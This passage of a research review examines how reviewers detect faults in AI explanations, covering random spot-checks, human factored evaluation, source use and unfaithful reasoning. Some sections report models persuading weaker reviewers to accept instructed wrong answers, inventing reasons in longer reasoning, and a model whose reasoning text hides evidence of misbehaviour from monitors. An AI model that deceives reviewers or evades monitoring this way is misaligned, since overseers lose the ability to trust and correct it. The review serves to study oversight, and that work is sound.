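The complete multiplication would be conclusive if the reviewer did it correctly, but their assumed success rate is only 93.8 per cent. A mistake in one of the five smaller checks is less likely to make the reviewer accept a false claim, because the other four can still show that it is false. The reviewer would accept too many false claims with four checks and reject too many true ones with six.

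The reviewer's reliability in this example comes from an assumed formula for how effort and mental load affect accuracy, not from measurements of people. The complete multiplication would also meet both targets if its assumed load were half as large. The example shows that several small checks can be better than one large one, but not how often they are.

### Faults among many true statements

A long explanation can be almost entirely right and still contain one serious error. In the 97-step calculation that a student reviewed with ReasonDiag, five random checks would have missed a single wrong step 95 per cent of the time.

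Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, study what a pass means in such cases. A reviewer checks b of a text's n claims, without checking any claim twice, and accepts the text if all of them are true. Let f be the number of false claims in an unreliable text, and p the chance, before any checks, that the text is reliable. The chance that an unreliable text passes, and the chance that a text is reliable once it has passed, are then

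Q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

P(reliable after a pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)Q)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n.

Assume the reviewer checks five claims, an unreliable text contains two false claims, and p is one half. An unreliable text of ten claims then passes 22 per cent of the time, and a pass raises the chance that the text is reliable to 82 per cent. With 80 claims, two of them still false, an unreliable text passes 88 per cent of the time, and a pass raises the chance of reliability only to 53 per cent. Adding true claims therefore helps an unreliable text pass, until a pass is almost no evidence of reliability. For a pass to raise the chance of reliability to at least 80 per cent, the reviewer would have to check 5 of the 10 claims but 40 of the 80.

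Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures by simulating checks on texts assembled from claims with known labels. The simulation assumes perfect checking, so it provides little evidence of how people would perform. Dilution was much weaker when the number of errors grew with the length of the text. When a fifth of the claims were false, the chance of reliability after a pass fell only from 82 to 76 per cent as the text grew from 10 claims to 80.

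Random checks therefore work best when a wrong conclusion requires many wrong steps. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove a version of this for a model that justifies its result to a reviewer with no opponent to challenge it. Their proof covers computations that rely on many human judgements or database lookups and are robust, so a small share of wrong answers cannot change the result. The reviewer can spot-check the answers, while a separate proof confirms that the model combined them correctly. Suppose a result would survive errors in any 5 per cent of the answers. If the result is wrong, more than 5 per cent of the answers must be wrong, and 59 perfect random checks would find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. If the result depends on every answer, the reviewer has to check them all.

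One proposal for making a task more robust is to ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. This may suit a summary of many independent sources, but it will not help with a proof, where one false step makes the argument invalid.

### Simulations with models as reviewers

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, without human participants, in which one model defended an answer with three to five supporting claims and another model reviewed it. Most of the runs come from *Trust but Verify*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The reviewing model could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim it found most suspicious, and the first model could then revise its answer. The reviewing model did not choose checks at random or use the evidence rule, so the simulations do not test the guarantees.

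They do test whether acceptance is a good sign when the first model never changed its answer. One set of questions was GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions. The other was 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge. (The two papers report different figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA; these are the later ones.)

| Answering and reviewing models | Accuracy of answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of the rest | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
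|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 57.4% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 36.9% | 73.5% |

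On GPQA, accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for the first two pairs. The difference for the Gemini pair could be due to chance. Its accepted answers were 97.3 per cent accurate mainly because nearly all its answers were right.

Haiku did worse on the harder test, where it accepted a larger share of Sonnet's wrong first answers than of its right ones. Its acceptance was, if anything, a slight reason to doubt an answer. That reversal could be due to chance, but Haiku's acceptance was clearly less useful than it had been on GPQA. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not judge at all. Human reviewers who follow their suspicions could make the same mistake. Choosing claims at random would at least lead them to unfamiliar ones, but they would still need the knowledge to check them.

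Challenging an answer caught some errors that repeating the question did not. On 12 GPQA questions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in eight separate attempts, and the challenge procedure did not accept that answer on 8 of the 12. It also did not accept Sonnet's answers to 27 questions that Sonnet had answered correctly all eight times.

In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1 per cent of runs. When they also told Sonnet that the reviewer was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing, the figure was 9.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. These results cover only two instructions, whereas the evidence rule is meant to hold against any strategy a model might use.

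### People judging one step at a time

The evidence rule needs a value for c, which nobody has measured for people reviewing AI explanations. An older experiment suggests c may be low when the checks require interpretation. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument if each person saw only one step, a method they called factored evaluation.

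Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote one claim about each, about half of which were true. They supported each claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Some participants judged whether the smaller claims, if true, supported the main one, and others judged whether the quotations supported a smaller claim. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers accepted the main claim only if every step seemed valid.

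The analysis covers 49 claims and 2,722 judgements, including some on simpler versions of the arguments. In the best result for the full arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, the method accepted nine of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

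Judgements of the same step varied widely, and people tended to believe claims even when they were false. In eight of the nine cases where people accepted a false claim, they overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the film was political and that Ebert was excited to see it spread, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. No step connected his excitement to the politics, and the opposing expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations.

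These people judged every step, so the errors did not come from skipping steps. Even when an argument is divided into small steps, some can still be hard to judge. For example, deciding whether four statements about a film support a fifth is harder than comparing two times on a schedule.

The evidence rule also requires the value of c to hold in every round, after any conversation, and even against a model that gives accurate replies in a confusing layout. Good average accuracy is not enough, because if reviewers are right 95 per cent of the time on average but only 60 per cent on a certain kind of step, a model could put its false claims in steps of that kind. Zhang and colleagues propose a study with human reviewers but have not yet run it.

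### Accepting a claim and trusting its explanation

Many explanations have no complete list of requirements. A doctor cannot list every way an argument for a diagnosis might be wrong, as an organiser can for clashes between two sessions. Without such a list, a reviewer can still check steps at random, but doesn't know how likely this is to expose a missing step or a faulty unstated assumption. Checking steps against a source also doesn't show whether the source is right.

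The guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the organiser rejects a schedule and the model submits another, the review starts again. If each false schedule had the full 5 per cent chance of acceptance and the reviews were independent, a model that submitted 20 false schedules would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

Random checks of a claim also cannot show whether the model's explanation is faithful. An organiser who accepts the schedule has evidence that it has no conflicts, but has learned nothing about how the model produced it. To test faithfulness, a reviewer would need to turn part of the explanation into a claim with its own list of cases to check. In the river example, the reviewer could write 200 questions comparing places and test the claim that the model's answers all follow its rule about hemispheres. If the model broke the rule in a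 third of them, eight random draws would include at least one violation 96 per cent of the time, provided the model answered each question consistently and the reviewer made no mistakes. No study has tried this. A pass would show that the rule probably predicts most of the 200 answers, but a model could give the same answers for other reasons.

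## Whether the checks catch the faults a model has

Choosing checks well only helps if one of the available checks can expose the fault. For example, a reviewer could re-derive every step of an explanation and still not learn that the model had copied the user's opinion, because none of the steps mentions the copying. The table compares the five kinds of fault with the four basic checks.

| Fault | Re-derive a step | Open a source | Ask a follow-up | Change the input | Main evidence |
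|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Yes, if the reviewer can solve the whole problem | Yes, if the source settles it | Sometimes | Sometimes, by producing a contradiction | Judges who could question a consultant were still wrong in 20–26% of sessions |
| Wrong step | Yes, with enough knowledge | Factual errors only | Sometimes | Rarely | In a new chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called its own Putnam step invalid (Arcuschin and colleagues) |
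| Misused source | No | Only if the source does not support the claim | Unreliable | Perhaps, by removing the source | About one citation in seven was unfaithful (Khan and Bhuyan) |
| Omitted factor | No | No | Depends on the model | Yes, if the reviewer alters that factor | One model named the cue in 38% of cases where it mattered, another in 1% (Karvonen and colleagues) |
| Rule not followed | No | No | Yes, if the question applies the rule to a new case | Yes, if the rule predicts a different answer | The river question with the places swapped (Arcuschin and colleagues) |

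The entries marked "no" follow from what each check involves, so they hold however the reviewer chooses it. The result of removing a source is hard to interpret, because a model that learned the answer in training may give it with or without the source. Most of the evidence for changing the input as a check comes from researchers who already knew what to change.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

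In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, with two possible answers per question. One asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Participants saw a reply from "Theta", a fictional model that was right half the time, and then gave their own answer. The reply included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

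Treating disagreement with Theta as a flag turns the results into hit rates and false-alarm rates.

| Theta's reply | Wrong answers rejected (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| With both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 51.5% |

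Explanations made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The sensitivity measure d′ was −0.33 for answers alone, −0.17 with an explanation and 0.15 with sources. The negative values mean people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, probably because the questions were about surprising facts. Adding an explanation to the sources cut the hit rate from 31.8 to 23.1 per cent.

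The software recorded no clicks on sources from 189 of the 308 participants, and only 45 clicked on one every time they had the chance. When people opened at least one source, they rejected only 37.0 per cent of wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When they had sources but left them closed, they rejected 24.2 per cent. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to click.

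Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People rejected 30.3 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7 per cent of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues had expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, but people accepted about 70 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations. Only three questions had such explanations, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions also lead people to reject right answers.

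*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared several kinds of explanation, including highlighted text and explanations by ChatGPT, with no explanation. The 136 participants did not perform significantly better in any condition. Those who trusted the AI less tended to do better, which is partly to be expected because half of its answers were wrong.

### Whether a justification reveals errors

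Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well a model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They call this property error verifiability. A rater first judges an answer without its justification, which sorts the answers into four groups. The measure is the average, across the groups, of the share judged correctly when the justification is available:

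v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

The four groups are wrong answers accepted at first (FP), wrong answers rejected at first (TN), right answers rejected at first (FN) and right answers accepted at first (TP). A rater who accepts everything scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right answers, for an average of 0.5. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the same rater's ordinary accuracy would be 90 per cent, despite catching no errors.

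To see how people use justifications, the researchers recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English. Each student judged 16 answers to competition mathematics problems, from a set of 40, eight with the justification and eight without it. They judged 83.6 per cent correctly without the justification (about 127 of 152) and 80.9 per cent with it (about 123 of 152), a difference that could easily be chance. The students could already assess most of the answers without help, so the justifications could help only a little.

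For their larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters. The raters' judgements agreed moderately well with the students' (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). More accurate models tended to score lower on v_bal, mainly because raters missed more of these models' wrong answers. This may be partly because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are on harder problems.

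Further training of a single model, the small open model Tulu3.1-8B, produced a similar pattern. On primary-school arithmetic, the raters caught 71.7 per cent of the wrong answers they had initially accepted from one version. After the next stage of training, which rewarded responses that people preferred, they caught 60.2 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the errors. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that training on human approval can make faults harder to detect.

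Two methods that added information to the justifications reliably helped the raters. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to show where they disagreed. For factual questions, it rewrote the justification using an external fact-check. Rewording the justifications or adding well-calibrated statements of confidence did not reliably help. A reviewer could try the mathematics method by requesting several independent solutions and checking the first step where they differ, though the researchers tested the method only with models as raters.

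### Research that increases confidence in a wrong answer

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people typically spent a minute or two on each question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers far more time in *Confirmation Bias*. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 answered 75 per cent correctly. The researchers told participants only that GPT-4 was right most of the time.

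Participants estimated the probability of each answer before and after seeing GPT-4's reply. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that reply.

The group with the research questions was right 73 per cent of the time and the other group 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75 per cent. The study had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

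Research helped people tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, because their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right. But it also rose when GPT-4 was wrong. One participant reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right.

The more often a search would find an error if there were one, the more it should reassure a reviewer when it finds nothing. Suppose a non-expert's search turns up contrary evidence for 30 per cent of wrong answers and never for right ones. A reviewer who starts out 75 per cent confident in an answer and finds nothing should then be only 81 per cent confident.

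Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 wrong answers and thought that only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, compared with 55 per cent of those GPT-4 had labelled high priority. People given the research questions became just as confident in wrong answers as people without them, but gained less confidence in right ones.

Recchia and colleagues also tested open-ended questioning. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, participants who chatted with GPT-3.5 about a question were right 69 per cent of the time, while the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants who also read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

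By contrast, Bowman and colleagues found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people working with a model outperformed both people and models working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that study's conversations about factual questions and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Recchia's team suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can improve accuracy without anyone detecting an error in an unfamiliar subject. Harder questions may also have prompted longer conversations, so the figures do not show that sending more messages caused mistakes.

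### Faults that a reader cannot see

All these experiments measured whether people reached the right answer, not whether they could tell if an explanation was faithful. Many readers may assume that it is. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants treated ChatGPT's explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some got that impression from the step-by-step format or the citations.

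Arcuschin and colleagues found several patterns of unfaithfulness in models' answers to pairs of opposite questions. A person reading only one explanation could not recognise them. In some pairs, the model changed a fact. It might give one release date for a film when asked whether the film came out before another, and a different date when asked whether it came out after. A reader who looked up the date could find a factual error in one explanation, but would need both explanations to see that the date had changed to support the same answer. In other pairs, the model switched arguments, as in the river example, or repeated its reasoning but failed to reverse its answer.

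The share of pairs that the researchers counted as unfaithful varied widely between models.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These figures do not estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful in general. The researchers collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question and be less accurate on the version whose correct answer was the opposite. A model whose explanations always omitted the same influence, without contradicting each other, would not be flagged. On the other hand, when the researchers collected many more responses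 from the eight models with the lowest rates, only about 76 per cent of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

More reasoning text did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful when the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On some questions, the model declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, but wrote more and invented reasons for a yes or a no under the higher one. A reader who saw only the longer text might have taken its length as a sign of care.

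Reviewers can also miss a fault because the model leaves the evidence out of its reasoning text. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning text of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* called the change from GPT-5.6 a "substantial decrease". According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, this means Astra's reasoning text contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

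If the text does not mention a forbidden action, a reader cannot find it by reading more carefully or by choosing steps at random, but a record of the commands the model ran or the files it changed might reveal it. The finding does not mean that Astra misbehaves more often. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It also says that the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so, and that OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

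### Measuring how well reviewers detect faults

To find out which checks work, researchers need explanations whose faults they already know. A suitable experiment could follow these steps:

1. Collect explanations that experts and repeated tests have found sound.
2. Create faulty versions, each with one fault of a known kind.
3. Give each reviewer a mixture of sound and faulty explanations, but never two versions of the same one.
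4. Record every source opened, question asked, input changed and step marked as checked, along with the time spent.
5. Ask reviewers who flag an explanation to locate the fault and name its kind.
6. Report hit rates and false-alarm rates separately for each kind of fault.

The overall hit rate can be high even when reviewers miss every fault of one kind. If 90 of 100 planted faults are wrong steps and ten are omitted factors, reviewers who catch 81 of the wrong steps and none of the omissions still score 81 per cent. Asking reviewers to name the fault also lets researchers calculate a false-alarm rate for each kind, such as how often reviewers report an omitted factor in a sound explanation.

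A record of what people checked matters because they can reject a wrong answer without finding anything wrong with it. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that when sources were available, participants correctly rejected about 169 wrong answers, about 112 of them (two-thirds) without opening a source. Some may have spotted a problem in the explanation, but others may have guessed. The verdicts alone would have made the sources look more useful as checks than they were.

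With a complete record, researchers can separate three reasons for missing a fault. Leaving aside lucky guesses,

chance of a hit = chance of checking the right place × chance that the check exposes the fault × chance that the reviewer then flags it

Suppose two groups of reviewers each flag 90 per cent of the faults their checks expose. The first group checks the right place 90 per cent of the time, and those checks expose the fault 40 per cent of the time. For the second group, these two rates are reversed. Both groups have a hit rate of 32 per cent, but the first needs better questions and the second needs to look in more places. Cross-Examiner's evaluation scored only how well formed the questions were, so it could not distinguish the two groups.

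Watching reviewers can change what they do. Participants in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, who had to think aloud, opened sources in 63.8 per cent of cases, compared with 25.8 per cent in the online experiment. The two studies also differed in other ways, but software that records checks in the background is probably less intrusive than an observer.

The share of faulty explanations also affects how reviewers behave. Reviewers who learn that half of the explanations are faulty will probably flag more than they would in a job where one in 50 is. Researchers could use a realistic share, though they would need many more explanations, or they could test several shares and compare the results.

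### Planted and natural faults

Researchers need a different method to plant each kind of fault. They can create a wrong step by changing a number, or a misused source by replacing a document with an irrelevant one. To create an omitted factor, they can add a cue to the prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and keep the explanations that do not mention it. Deleting a sentence about a factor from an explanation works only if that factor influenced the answer. To study abandoned rules, researchers could use pairs of questions on which a model has already contradicted itself, and let reviewers run the model or look up its stored replies.

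Natural faults can be too rare to give an experiment enough cases. DeepSeek R1's fault rate of 0.37 per cent, for example, is only about 18 of the 4,834 pairs.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. If a researcher changes one number in a calculation, the later steps may visibly contradict it. A model that makes the same mistake often carries it through the later steps, so they stay consistent with it. Researchers also tend to plant faults they can think of, and may exaggerate them when trial participants miss the subtle ones, as Khanna and colleagues did in their study of After-Action Review. Natural mistakes may also be concentrated in obscure subjects, where reviewers know least.

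The difference could also be in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues obtained explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct. A model following such an instruction might argue more persuasively than one that made the mistake unprompted, or it might contradict itself more often. They describe these explanations as similar in nature to ChatGPT's replies to the plain questions, but they did not test whether people detected errors equally well in both. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers planted and natural faults of the same kind and comparing how often they detect each.

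Software that searches for a model's weaknesses could supply more natural faults. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a system that starts with questions from an existing test and writes new ones, using web searches and computer code to establish the right answers. It alternates between broad searches for new topics and narrow searches that vary a particular question. To decide which earlier question v to build on next, it calculates

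score(v) = failure rate of v + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

The failure rate is the share of new questions based on v that the model got wrong. N(v) is the number of times the system has built on v, N(u) is the same count for the question one level above it, and β controls how strongly the system favours less explored questions. Suppose β is 0.5 and N(u) is 12. A question that led to six failures in ten attempts scores 0.85, while one that led to one failure in two attempts scores 1.06. The system would choose the second, because two attempts are too few to estimate its failure rate reliably.

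The system then groups failures by the kind of mistake as well as the topic. For failures at the edge of a group, it also finds the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. After checking the accompanying explanations, researchers could use the failures as faulty items in a review experiment and the similar successes as sound ones. Reviewers would then have to recognise the mistake rather than flag every explanation on a difficult topic.

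The search finds failures far more often than ordinary use would. Grok-4.1-fast, one of the 12 models tested, failed 35 to 47 per cent of the questions, depending on which existing test supplied the starting points. The system is therefore useful for collecting faults, but not for estimating how common they are. Huang and colleagues also limit it to questions with verifiable answers, so it detects wrong answers but would not detect an unfaithful explanation for a right one.

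### Comparing scripted and adaptive questions

None of the experiments covered so far randomly assigned reviewers to scripted or adaptive questions and measured whether they found known faults. Recchia and colleagues came closest. They randomly gave some reviewers questions written for the answer under review, but reviewers in both groups could research whatever they liked. Khanna and colleagues randomly assigned people to a set procedure, but the procedure changed several things at once.

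Zhang and colleagues propose a human study with three conditions:

| Condition | What the reviewer does | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| One complete review | Checks the whole claim at once | The baseline |
| Small checks with fixed evidence | Makes a series of small checks, using an index of evidence prepared in advance | Against the baseline, whether dividing the work helps |
| Small checks with evidence on request | Makes the same kind of small checks, but asks for the evidence | Against fixed evidence, whether supplying it on request helps |

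All three groups would review matched claims with the same records, tools and total time, including time spent choosing questions and finding evidence. The researchers would randomly assign people to the groups within each level of expertise. They would record each challenge, the evidence supplied, the checks performed and the reason for stopping. The main result would be how often reviewers accept false claims and reject true ones as they do more checks.

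That design would not show whether scripted or adaptive questions work better, because its last two conditions differ in how reviewers get evidence. A test of how questions are chosen should let all three groups request the same evidence and run the model on new inputs. One group would use a script, another would choose questions after reading the explanation, and the third would ask questions drawn at random from a longer list. If the groups couldn't run the model, none of them could reliably find omitted factors or abandoned rules.

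The study would also need explanations with each of the five kinds of fault, because Zhang and colleagues' version tests only whether a claim is true. The script's writers should know the five kinds but not the specific faults planted. The script should be able to catch some of these faults, and others should depend on a rule that appears only in the explanation. A script would probably do better on the first group and adaptive questions on the second, so using only one group would favour one method.

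Reviewers with a script do not have to think of questions, so they can probably ask more of them in 20 minutes. Giving everyone the same time would show which method works better in practice, but researchers would need to give everyone the same number of checks to find out which method produces better questions. They could also ask the model each question several times for both the sound and the faulty version of an explanation. The replies would show whether the question helps tell the two versions apart or merely fits the text.

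Such a study would have to be large. Researchers would need about 385 judgements of faulty explanations per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50 to 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Comparing two groups on five kinds of fault would therefore take about 3,850 judgements. If each person reviewed ten faulty explanations and ten sound ones, the study would need about 385 reviewers, and more if some reviewers were much better than others at finding faults. With about 154 reviewers, a first study could compare scripted and adaptive questions on two faults: an omitted factor, which the script covers, and an abandoned rule, which it does not.
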